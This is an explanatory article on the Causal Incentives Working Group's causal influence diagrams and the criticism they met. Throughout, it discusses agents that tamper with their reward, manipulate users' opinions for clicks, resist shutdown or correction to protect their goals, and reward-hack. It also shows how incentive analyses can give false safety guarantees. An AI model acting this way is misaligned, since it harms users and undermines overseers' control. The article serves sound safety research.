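# The Causal Incentives Working Group: reception, criticism and influence

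## What did the working group propose?

The Causal Incentives Working Group brings together researchers who use causal models to study what artificial agents have reason to do. Its founders were Ryan Carey, then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tom Everitt of the AI company DeepMind. A notice from the institute dates the founding to late 2020, while Carey's CV gives 2021. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis that grew out of the group's work, Carey (2024) recalls earlier conversations with Everitt, in 2019, about the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and their possible use in AI safety. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), lists thirteen members across seven institutions.

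The group worked on the gap between what designers want from a machine and the measure of success they have to give it. For open-ended tasks, the two rarely match. Carey's thesis cites the racing game Coast Runners, in which an agent learned to maximise its score by repeatedly collecting power-ups instead of completing the track. Such a mismatch becomes dangerous when the agent can raise its score by influencing the people or altering the machinery around it. A content recommender might change its users' tastes so that they click more, a system might resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal, and a learning agent might tamper with whatever computes its reward. This behaviour can raise the score without being written into the objective, because the objective is causally connected to things the agent can affect.

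### Drawing an agent's situation

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a picture of those connections. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the group's central paper, includes one for a system that chooses which posts to show a user. The designers want the system to get clicks, but not by manipulating the user's opinions.

The diagram's chance nodes stand for facts that the agent does not directly choose, which here are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. A decision node, drawn as a rectangle by convention, stands for the choice of posts. A utility node stands for what the agent is trying to maximise, in this case clicks.

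An arrow from one node to another means that an outside change to the first could change the second. The original opinions affect both the system's model and the later opinions. The posts affect the later opinions, and both affect clicks. The posts affect clicks directly because some are more interesting than others. An arrow into a decision node, however, is an information link, which marks something the agent can see when it chooses. The only information link here runs from the model of the user's opinions to the choice of posts, so the system has to rely on its model because it cannot see the opinions themselves.

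The group requires every arrow in an influence diagram to be causal. Decision analysts had used these diagrams without that requirement for decades to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues give small examples in which two diagrams fit the same probabilities under every policy, but only the one with the true causal arrows gives the right answer about incentives.

The diagram also rests on the assumption that the agent behaves as though it were maximising the utility node. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that this utility is "a kind of fiction", since a system may never receive another reward after training. They claim that it will still act as if it were pursuing its training reward, and that the fiction therefore predicts its behaviour.

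A CID shows that clicks depend on opinions but not how. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) specifies how. It gives every chance and utility node a function that computes the node's value from its parents and its own random term, and it assigns probabilities to the random terms. The decision node has no function until someone supplies a policy, a rule that turns what the agent sees into a choice. One can then compute counterfactuals, such as how many clicks the same user would have given to the same post with different opinions. Many different SCIMs fit any one graph, which limits what can be proved from the graph alone.

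### Four incentive concepts

The 2021 paper defines four concepts, all for diagrams with a single decision. Such a diagram can still represent a long task, because the choice of an entire policy can count as one decision.

A variable has positive *value of information* if the agent could expect more utility by observing it before choosing. Carey's thesis illustrates this with a game in which a player earns one point for guessing how a fair coin has landed. Guessing blind earns 0.5 on average and seeing the coin earns 1, so the value of information is 0.5. The graphical criterion, which needs only the diagram, is whether the variable and a utility that the decision affects are d-connected, meaning that information can still flow between them once the agent's choice and its other observations are known. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues,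 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat based on a step count. The user's true physical activity would be worth knowing, but an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count would not, because it would add nothing to the step count.

There is a *response incentive* on a variable when every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on that variable. One can test for this by deleting the information links from observations that the agent can ignore without loss, then looking for a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from the variable to the decision. The paper imagines a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, in a cohort where race affects which school a student attends, school quality affects grades, and gender does not affect grades. The predictor therefore has a response incentive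 on race, by way of the school, and none on gender. Taking the school out of the inputs removes the incentive. The response is unwelcome in this case, and Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate a standard definition of fairness exactly when there is a response incentive on the sensitive attribute. A response can also be desirable, as when a designer wants a system to respond to a shutdown button.

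A variable has positive *value of control* if the agent could do better given the power to set it. The test is whether a directed path runs from the variable to utility, again after deleting the useless information links. This overpredicts what an agent will try to influence, because it includes variables the agent cannot affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no way to bring that about. Likewise, the recommender might do better if users had arrived with different opinions, but it cannot change the opinions they arrived with.

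The *instrumental control incentive* repairs this by asking for means as well as motive. Write $D$ for the decision, $U$ for total utility and $X$ for the variable in question. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have taken had the agent chosen $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that results when $X$ takes that value while the agent's actual decision stands in every other respect. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$, given that the agent observes $o$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ some alternative decision $d$ gives

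$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

In a blog post for a wider audience, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the instrumental control incentive using two copies of the decision. One copy acts on the world only through $X$, and the other acts through every other route. If the first copy affects utility, the incentive is present. The inequality can go in either direction, so an agent that avoids an action because of its effect on $X$ also meets the definition. Pure side effects do not count, so there is no instrumental control incentive on $X$ if $X$ has no influence on utility, even if a policy changes $X$ a great deal.

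Under the graphical criterion, a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node.

Older discussions use different names for some of these concepts. Value of information was originally called an "observation incentive", value of control an "intervention incentive", and the instrumental control incentive a "control incentive". The group's website marks the two preprints that used those terms as superseded by the 2021 paper.

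### What a path proves

The paper proves that each of the four criteria is sound and complete. A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no SCIM that fits the graph has that incentive. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one SCIM that fits the graph has it.

The proofs for instrumental control are easy to sketch. If there is no path from the decision through $X$ to utility, then either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change utility. Either way, $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ whatever the functions and probabilities, which proves soundness. To prove completeness, it is enough to show that whenever such a path exists, some model contains the incentive. In one such model, the agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is zero. The best choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$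 instead takes the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the utility falls to 0, so the model contains the incentive.

A missing path is strong evidence that there is no incentive, because that conclusion holds whatever numbers are filled in. But if the path is present, it shows only that some set of numbers would create the incentive, so the actual system may have a faint incentive or none.

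### The recommender with numbers

The figures in this example are invented, not taken from the paper. Suppose the system can show a neutral post, which leaves the user's opinions unchanged, or a polarising post, which shifts them.

| Post | Expected clicks, with any shift in opinions | Expected clicks if opinions stayed as they were |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Polarising | 0.7 | 0.4 |

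A system that maximises actual clicks shows the polarising post, because its expected clicks are 0.7 and the neutral post's are 0.5. If the user saw the polarising post but held the opinions that the neutral post would have left, expected clicks would drop to 0.4, which is 0.1 below the neutral post. The polarising post is therefore ahead only because its effect on the user's opinions adds 0.3. Since 0.4 differs from the optimal policy's 0.7, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions under the definition. The diagram allows for this incentive because it has a path from posts through later opinions to clicks.

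The incentive would disappear if the polarising post earned 0.7 whatever the user's opinions. The system would still show the post and opinions would still shift, but the shift would add nothing to the score. If the 0.4 were 0.69 instead, the incentive would exist but hardly matter, and the graph would be the same in all three cases.

Everitt and colleagues propose to change the objective. Instead of actual clicks, the system earns the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. With the figures in the table, the polarising post now scores 0.4 and the neutral post 0.5, so the choice flips. In the new diagram no path runs from the posts through the later opinions to utility, and soundness then guarantees that no instrumental control incentive on those opinions remains, whatever the true numbers are. The system still has a reason to show posts that people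 like. (The group later generalised this kind of redesign under the name of path-specific objectives.)

The guarantee holds only if the click model predicts what the designers intend. Everitt and colleagues warn that it must predict what the user would do with their original opinions, without "baking in" changes caused by earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would receive if it were offered on its own. Carey's thesis adds that clicks from a user with unchanged opinions are a counterfactual quantity, which nobody can observe directly and designers can infer only under further assumptions. The redesigned system can also still change opinions by accident. If the polarising post had scored 0.6 with the original opinions, the system would still have shown it and changed the user's opinions as a side effect.

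### The promise

The group also offered a common notation. Proposals for safe AI had been developed separately, each with its own concepts, which made them hard to compare. In their 2019 paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues redrew many of the best-known proposals as CIDs. In two of these, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling, an agent learns what a human wants. The diagram for the first has an arrow directly from the human's preferences to the reward, while in the second the path goes through the human's feedback on the agent's behaviour. The agent's actions can affect that feedback, so by the later criterion, reward modelling could give the agent an incentive to influence it.

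The same paper analyses a system that answers questions about the future and is rewarded for accuracy. If people trust its forecast that a company's shares will be worthless, the forecast may bankrupt the company and so come true. The diagram shows this as a path from the answer, through the state of the world, to the reward. One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, cuts the path by scoring the answer against what would have happened had nobody read it. Researchers who were not using these diagrams devised this remedy, but it makes the same cut as in the recommender.

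In their blog post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues also argued that most kinds of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model of the agent's world. The 2021 paper describes this reliance on causal structure as both a strength and a weakness. An analyst can rule out an incentive without knowing any numbers, but cannot compare the strength of two incentives and has to know the causal relationships first. The paper argues, however, that many of these relationships follow directly from how the designers build the agent and its objective.

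By 2023 the group's aims had broadened. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues hoped that a causal understanding of agents would help designers avoid especially risky configurations and give regulators a better idea of what to look for and what should count as sufficient evidence that a system is safe.

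## What did alignment researchers praise, and what did they doubt?

Most published reactions to the group's work are informal. They are comments on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where AI safety researchers post and discuss their work, and answers from one public question-and-answer session. Many respond to a single paper, and few are longer than several paragraphs.

### What the praise was for

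In 2019 Everitt and colleagues announced their paper on safety frameworks in a forum post, asking readers whether its diagrams were accurate and helpful and which frameworks were missing. The paper diagrammed reward modelling, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and more elaborate proposals, including debate and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In debate, two systems argue about a question, and the one that convinces a human judge earns the reward. In IDA, a person answers a hard question by combining weaker systems' answers to simpler ones, and a stronger system then learns from the result.

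One commenter really liked the paper's layout, idea and diagrams but raised two objections. Another found the paper useful and accepted that such an approach was critical for some purposes. This commenter had worked on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it, and thought the diagrams could deal explicitly with one class of such failures.

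A later reader found CIDs interesting but said they did not "really seem all that useful", and recommended the paper mainly for its short explanations of other people's proposals. But the reader understood reward modelling better after seeing its diagram, and thought the small difference between that diagram and the one for CIRL was a promising way to investigate safety guarantees.

In June 2021, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a post by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, summarised the group's first two years. The education organisation BlueDot Impact later released a narrated version as a resource for its AI Safety Fundamentals courses. This shows that the course organisers thought the post worth teaching, but not what they thought of the method's prospects.

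Paul Christiano, one of the originators of IDA, was the best-known researcher to comment, in *AMA*, an "ask me anything" session on the Alignment Forum from 30 April to 1 May 2021. He thought it was a good idea to apply this kind of analysis to deployed reinforcement-learning systems. He also saw value in getting reinforcement-learning researchers to think through such questions formally, and expected the group's work to make that easier and the conclusions more often correct.

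In a later forum discussion of safety teams at AI companies, a commenter said they "unqualifiedly love" the group. The commenter judged alignment theory by whether it works on deep learning as soon as it comes out, and named the group as one of three lines of research that seemed to have "somewhat" passed that test.

Most of this praise is for clarity. The diagrams helped people understand proposals and ask precise questions, but none of these commenters described a hazard they had found using a diagram.

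### What the boxes leave out

In a reply to the 2019 post, Charlie Steiner doubted that the diagrams held enough information to be very useful, because each box stands for a complicated function and an analyst usually learns far more about an AI system from what is inside the boxes than from how they connect. Steiner had once drafted a similar scheme for systems that learn human values, but dropped it because it suited a few standard cases and was more trouble than it was worth elsewhere. He also thought that if a diagram makes sense only with the text beside it, the text may be enough by itself.

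He also pointed out that people can divide the same system into boxes in different ways. The paper's diagrams for CIRL and IDA divided up their algorithms so differently that they couldn't be meaningfully compared.

One of the paper's authors replied that the frameworks themselves were different kinds of thing, and that drawing them had made this visible. CIRL is a high-level idea, roughly that a system somehow infers what people want from what they do, whereas IDA comes with a fairly detailed training criterion. The author agreed that modellers have to choose how much to include in each node, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and merging nodes. But CIDs have a formal semantics, meaning that fixed rules determine what each arrow means. The author had looked for such rules for information-flow diagrams, the kind Steiner had tried, and had found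 none. Steiner called these good points, but suggested that the paper was still using its diagrams in a "communicative / metaphorical way".

The formal semantics answers part of the objection. If a missing arrow represents a definite claim about cause and effect, a critic can show that the claim is false. But the rules do not determine which variables the modeller should draw. The paper's basic diagram of reinforcement learning, for example, has a single node for the state of the world at each step. A reader can see that the agent might gain by altering the reward function instead of doing the task only in a finer version, which gives the reward function, physically part of that world, its own node. Someone who had not already thought of that danger would have had little reason to split the node.

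A newsletter reviewer found a related problem in Everitt's 2019 work on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever computes its reward. One test environment imitated the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where players change the rules by pushing words. The researchers classed moving the word "Reward", so that rocks became rewarding, as tampering. The reviewer, who knew the game, would have called it a legitimate way to play. A causal graph cannot settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on what the designers meant the agent to do.

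By 2023 the group was claiming less on this point. In the comments on *Causality*, a post by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, a reader asked about the reference problem, or how to determine which things in the world a model's variables refer to. A member of the group conceded that causality does not solve this problem in general, and said this was partly why the group mostly used causality as a language for describing AI systems precisely.

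### Objectives built on counterfactuals

The first commenter on the 2019 paper doubted one of its success stories, the counterfactual oracle, which scores an answer as if nobody had read it. The commenter said that the proposal contained black boxes. An automated process has to do the scoring, and the designers need reasons to think that it measures the right quantity and that the system cannot manipulate it. The commenter added that clever proposals like this tend to produce safety measures "we don't see how to break", which can probably still be broken. One of the paper's authors agreed that the argument was valid only under those assumptions about the scoring.

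Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman made a sharper version of this criticism by early 2021, in *Counterfactual control incentives*. They criticized Carey and colleagues' redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for the clicks that users would have given with their original opinions. They applied the same idea to a mobile game in which the system picks a new player's first opponent and profits when the player buys equipment. If a stronger opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the player may credit the weapon and buy one. The counterfactual objective is meant to prevent this by rewarding the system for what the player would have spent with their original ranking of the weapons.

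In the first version of the example, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. Either way, the player learns that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword distorts the ranking. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it gains nothing from the flashy one.

The second version replaces the flashy sword with a flashy mace. Watching a mace in use also begins to teach the player to fight with one, so the ranking and the skill now change together.

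| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Skill the player picks up | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Weapons equal | Sword | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace better | Mace | Mace |
| Mace, with the original ranking restored | Weapons equal | Mace | Never observed |

The redesigned objective depends on the last row, for which the system has no data. The system could infer that players buy maces because they overrate them, in which case the fix works. It could also infer that players buy maces because they have learned to use them, in which case the original ranking doesn't affect the prediction and the system keeps promoting the mace. Both inferences fit all the system's data. Even if the missing case occasionally turns up, it may come from very unusual players. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' relative power and buys the mace for its looks, and whose behaviour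 then shapes how the system treats everyone.

A member of the group called the post "a great critique" and agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even without a control incentive on it. The group had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" partly to mark that distinction. One of the post's authors replied that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent could learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the player. The member accepted that there might be "some interesting subtleties lurking there".

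Armstrong and Gorman's example showed that ordinary training data may not be enough to build an objective whose reward actually depends on the player's original ranking, and that a designer could draw the right diagram and still end up with the wrong system. The example does not refute the graphical criterion, which concerns such an objective. Another commenter noticed that the post had left the criterion unquestioned.

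Other readers were more hopeful. One, in the discussion under *Counterfactual control incentives*, called managing incentives through counterfactuals very promising and under-explored, and gave an example where it works. A recommender shows a user up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. The user clicks a cat post half the time. They click the first panda post 40% of the time, but doing so makes them so fond of pandas that they click every panda post after it. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the system has to ignore the change in the user's taste, it calculates only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts and shows cats.

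The same commenter warned that the redesign cannot help if every available post changes opinions. In the mace example, designers could give the player's skill the same counterfactual treatment as the ranking. But each further variable they treat this way leaves the system less able to raise sales, and eventually it may do no better than picking opponents at random.

### Christiano's doubts

Christiano warned that all his answers in the session were half-baked and that some concerned work he did not know well. He gave three reasons to doubt that the group's framework could replace or complement other safety work. He was somewhat more excited about Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical approach to how agents learn.

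His first reason was that most of the systems people want to deploy will have problematic control incentives. Even an exhaustive test for these incentives could not be used to screen systems, because nearly every useful system would fail it. His second was that analysts would therefore need to know in much more detail what the incentives are and how a particular agent responds to them. Once they knew this, it was less clear why they would still need a general framework.

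Lastly, Christiano thought that the formalism did not capture some important incentives, so nobody should rely on it for actual assurance. He described an agent A that predicts the world and an agent B that optimises A's predictions about B's own actions. One would want to say that this system has an incentive to manipulate the world, but he did not see an easy way to express that. B is scored on A's forecast, so a diagram of B's situation may contain no path from its action through the world to its utility. B will still favour whatever actions A expects to have the rewarded effect.

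A member of the group replied that they basically agreed on the facts but drew a more favourable conclusion. They accepted that removing control incentives on every variable was infeasible. The "more modest goal" was to take particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and prove either how to remove the incentive or that nobody can do so under realistic assumptions. They said a proof of impossibility would also be useful, as a reason to put resources into learning-based approaches.

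The member also agreed that safety sometimes depends on more specific quantities than whether a decision affects a variable. The group had privately discussed asking whether a decision pushes a variable towards a particular value, and was open to other ideas. The member took Christiano's point about missed incentives to cover cases where an agent has reason to influence something that does not itself bring reward. The group had begun to study these as "side-effect incentives" and had not decided whether they were less dangerous than instrumental ones. In a separate reply, the group addressed the example of A and B, which it expected to handle with diagrams for several agents. That work was unfinished, but the writer was "pretty confident" of reaching a good account.

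The first reply also admitted that the group had not engaged much with safety over the past year, partly because its projects had to fit within members' doctorates. The same would be true of the coming year, although the group expected to study safety more now that some of the framework was in place.

The narrower aim is a good answer to the complaint about filters. A test that nearly every system fails can still be useful when applied to one variable at a time. It helps an overseer to know that a system has nothing to gain by influencing its shutdown button, even if it has reason to influence other things. The reply did less to address Christiano's second reason, because the group did not yet have the quantities he wanted. Carey's (2024) thesis later made progress on side effects by adding "impact incentives", which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence earns utility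 or is only a by-product.

### Presence and strength

Carey's thesis also comes close to Christiano's view on the question of detail. Its graphical criteria and theorems show only whether an incentive is present, not how strong it is, and Carey lists this as a limit on their relevance to safety. Much of the behaviour that people care about may depend on precisely how one variable responds to another. When he analysed safe shutdown, for example, it was not enough to know that an instruction has some effect on the agent.

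Measuring strength is hard even in principle, because the definitions depend on counterfactuals that no experiment can observe. Carey concludes that researchers will have to make more independence assumptions or find definitions that are easier to test.

He concludes that future work should "err toward" starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. His example is getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Response incentives could provide a first pass by identifying which observations would change an optimal agent's choice. A full treatment would also have to ask how much each observation matters and whether the system can report its reasons at all, a question that has little to do with incentives.

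This is a substantial concession from one of the group's founders. If Christiano is right that most systems worth deploying will have problematic incentives, then analysts most need to know how strong those incentives are, and the graph does not show that.

### Training objective and learned goal

The critics discussed so far accept that the agent pursues the utility in the diagram. The 2019 paper defended this assumption by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. On this view, treating a machine as an agent that optimises its reward is justified if it predicts what the machine does, even if nothing inside the machine corresponds to its utility. Everitt and colleagues thought that existing systems already met this condition and that more advanced ones increasingly would. They acknowledged that the stance could be misleading, for instance about systems that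 have limited rationality or that become less goal-directed by modifying themselves.

The commenter who had questioned counterfactual oracles objected here too. Citing work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, the commenter said that trained agents do not usually act as if they were optimising the training reward, so even a perfect method for inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour alone would often give a different objective from the one used in training. A co-author replied that this was a "fair point" and that they should probably weaken the claim.

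Suppose that a recommender trains on clicks, and that angry headlines happen to get the most clicks throughout its training. It might learn to favour angry headlines themselves, and keep showing them to users who never click on them. A diagram with clicks as the utility node would then predict its behaviour badly. Cutting the path from opinions to clicks might not help either, because the system is no longer choosing posts to get clicks. The theorems would still be true of an optimal policy for the training objective, but this system does not follow one.

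The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a general argument of this kind in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward in reinforcement learning is primarily a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent trained this way need not come to value reward or anything else that accompanied reward in training. He concluded that any reasoning that assumes agents optimise reward is suspect until it has other support. One reader objected that Turner was assuming earlier researchers had used the premise in the mistaken sense. Even so, anyone who puts training reward in the utility node needs to argue that the trained system will pursue it.

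The group came to treat reward hacking and misgeneralisation as separate problems. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (2023), Ward, Everitt and colleagues use "reward hacking" for cases where a system optimises a badly specified objective without doing the intended task. They contrast it with misgeneralisation, in which the feedback may have been correct but the system extrapolates from it in unintended ways. The 2021 incentive criteria address reward hacking directly, but they apply to misgeneralisation only if an analyst can independently find out what the system learned to pursue.

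## Can the method be used when nobody knows the causal graph?

The graphical criteria require a correct causal graph. To draw one, an analyst has to know which variables matter, how they affect each other, what the agent decides and what it pursues. Someone who writes a small simulated task knows all of this. With a large trained network, researchers have the weights and can observe the behaviour, but they have no graph of its environment, goals or decisions. Carey suggests this is one reason only a handful of later projects have tried incentive concepts in practical experiments.

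The group argued in 2021 that many of the arrows in the causal graph follow from how designers build an agent and its objective. That is fair for the parts designers build, but knowing the design is not enough to work out how posts change a reader's opinions or what a network came to pursue during training.

### What a missing arrow costs

An appendix to Carey's thesis shows how easy it is to get the wrong answer. An agent chooses $D$, which is 0 or 1. A variable $W$ copies the choice, and utility is $U = W + D$. The best choice is 1, which gives a utility of 2, half of it through $W$. If the agent still chose 1 but $W$ took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, utility would be 1, so there is an instrumental control incentive on $W$.

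Suppose a modeller leaves out the arrow from $W$ to $U$ and writes $U = 2D$. Because $W$ always equals $D$, both models give the same probabilities under every policy. But the faulty diagram has no path from the decision through $W$ to utility, so the criterion rules out the incentive. To discover the mistake, someone would have to set $W$ independently of $D$ and see whether utility changed, since no amount of watching the agent would reveal it.

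Omitting an arrow from the causal graph is a more serious mistake than including an unnecessary one, which can only raise a false alarm. A missing arrow can produce a false guarantee, and guarantees are the main thing the criteria offer.

### Reward tampering

The fix for reward tampering that the group proposed in 2019 depends heavily on how the modeller draws the causal graph. Suppose an agent earns reward for collecting diamonds and can alter its reward function so that rocks count too. An ordinary agent may do so, because it expects more reward afterwards. The proposed agent also predicts each plan's outcome, but scores that outcome with its current reward function. Rocks are worth nothing under that function, so the agent gains nothing by making them count.

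The proposal has two versions. In one, the agent takes into account that changing its reward function would change its later behaviour, so it has a reason to protect its present reward function and may resist people who want to correct it. In the other, the agent ignores this effect when it plans, which removes that reason.

A newsletter reviewer who liked the causal analysis was less hopeful about the fix. It seemed to require detailed knowledge of counterfactual rewards, the rewards the agent would have earned under a reward function no longer in place. It also needed a very sharp boundary between changing the reward function and changing the world in a way that happens to affect reward, which the reviewer expected to be fuzzy in real problems. The reviewer who had disputed the *Baba Is You* example agreed. The fix removes the agent's motive for moving the word "Reward" if the word's position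 belongs to the reward function, but it stops the agent from playing well if the position is an ordinary part of the puzzle.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised this kind of fix. They separate out the "delicate" parts of the world, for which it is hard to write a good reward and which deliberate influence can easily harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent then maximises

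$$U_{a, Z_{\bar a}},$$

the utility that would result if it took action $a$ while the delicate state $Z$ developed as it would have under some default action $\bar a$. No path runs from the action through $Z$ to this objective, so there is no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

In the simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. If designers treat the person's position as delicate and assume by default that the person stays put, the short path gives no reward and the agent takes the long one. The agent can still respond to events, so if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

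Farquhar and colleagues also used an existing simulation of a recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A click earns 1 and makes that type of user more likely to return. Users also grow slightly fonder of the topics they see. Training ran for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps the best-scoring recommenders in a population replaced the worst. The path-specific version computed the scores used for this selection with users' preferences held at their default values.

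The researchers tried three defaults: the preferences that would have developed under random recommendations, a forecast of how preferences normally change, and the users' initial preferences. Across 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time. They did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because users came to like what they saw. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects the system has no incentive to cause are unlikely to harm it.

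To use the method outside a simulation, designers would need to know a good deal:

- which variables make up the world, and how they affect each other;
- which of them are delicate, which is partly an ethical decision;
- the current value of the delicate ones, although beliefs and preferences are hard to observe;
- how the delicate ones would have developed under the default.

Experiments alone cannot supply everything the objective requires once a task has several steps. For example, a user's loyalty after the first recommendation affects later clicks directly and can also affect how their preferences develop. The objective uses loyalty's actual value for the direct effect and its default value for the effect through preferences, and no single run contains both. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on further assumptions, which are easy to justify in a simulation whose equations they know.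 Their experiment is good evidence that the method works with a known graph, but it does not test the method without one.

Carey states the requirement for a real recommender a little more loosely, saying that designers need either the agent's own causal model of how it manipulates users or knowledge of how users' preferences evolve naturally. Most cutting-edge systems do not explicitly use causal models, and user data may be expensive. The redesigned system may also perform worse than the one it replaces.

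### Finding the agent by experiment

The group first approached the problem of an unknown causal graph by trying to discover the graph. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe got wider.

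Their running example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left.

A mechanised causal graph gives each variable an extra node for the mechanism behind it. In the mouse example, the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

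1. Hold everything fixed except two nodes, change one, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Moving the cheese to the left changes the mouse's decision rule, so an arrow runs from the cheese mechanism to the rule.
2. Repeat the test for each arrow between mechanisms with some effects cut off. If position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position is only a means. It still adapts to the mechanism for getting cheese when nothing lies downstream of the cheese, so cheese is an end. This adaptation must also disappear when the mouse's choice has no effects, because an agent adapts for the sake of consequences.
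3. Label as decisions the variables whose mechanisms adapt in this way, and as utilities the ends they adapt to. Assign connected decisions and utilities to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every intervention and that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The agent must also have a chance to learn about each change. One of the remaining assumptions fails when a human and a robot share a utility, and the procedure then identifies one agent instead of two.

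Even when the assumptions hold, somebody has to choose the variables and say how to measure and change each one, and the labels depend on that choice. If the chosen variables omit the true utility, the procedure labels the causes of that utility as utilities instead. Charlie Steiner had raised this difficulty about dividing a system into boxes, and the experiments do not remove it.

A reinforcement-learning policy usually stops changing when training ends, so by this definition the policy alone is generally not an agent, but the policy and its training process together are. To test how such a system adapts, an experimenter may have to retrain it in a changed environment, which takes little compute for a toy program but a great deal for a large model.

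The paper was more useful as a check on diagrams the group had already drawn. One diagram showed a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones, which the 2021 paper had said has no incentive to control users' opinions. If engineers fit the click model to past behaviour, a change in how people react to posts changes the model, which changes the recommender's policy. The recommender is then adapting to the way its posts influence people, but the original diagram looks the same whether or not this happens. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", and that analysts can trust the criteria only when no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism. An ordinary CID does not show whether this condition holds, so the analyst has to find out some other way.

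They also took up a criticism that Christiano had made privately in 2019, which resembles his later example of agents A and B. In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If a modeller draws only the critic as an agent, the diagram doesn't show the whole system's incentive to influence the world. The procedure reveals this mistake by finding two agents. But the criterion for instrumental control covers only one agent, and the paper left a version for several agents to future work. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the incentive.

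### Is the graph already inside the agent?

Richens and Everitt (2024) argue in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned a causal model, and that people can extract it. They were replying to some critics' doubts that causal methods for safety were practical, given how hard causal models are to learn.

Their theorem concerns an agent that makes good decisions after many kinds of change to its environment, given only a description of each change. The changes, called local interventions, include fixing a variable or shifting its value, and the environment may undergo a random mixture of them. Regret, $\delta$, is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If regret is zero under all such mixtures, for almost all environments the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every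 variable that affects utility. If regret is small, the policies determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$.

The proof uses the points where the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose option 1 beats option 0 by 3 points after change A and loses by 1 point after change B. If A happens with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the best choice switches where $3p = 1 - p$, at $p = 0.25$. An observer who sees only where the switch happens learns the ratio between the two differences. From enough such switches, the observer can work out the whole model.

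Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To keep judging patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases relate to symptoms.

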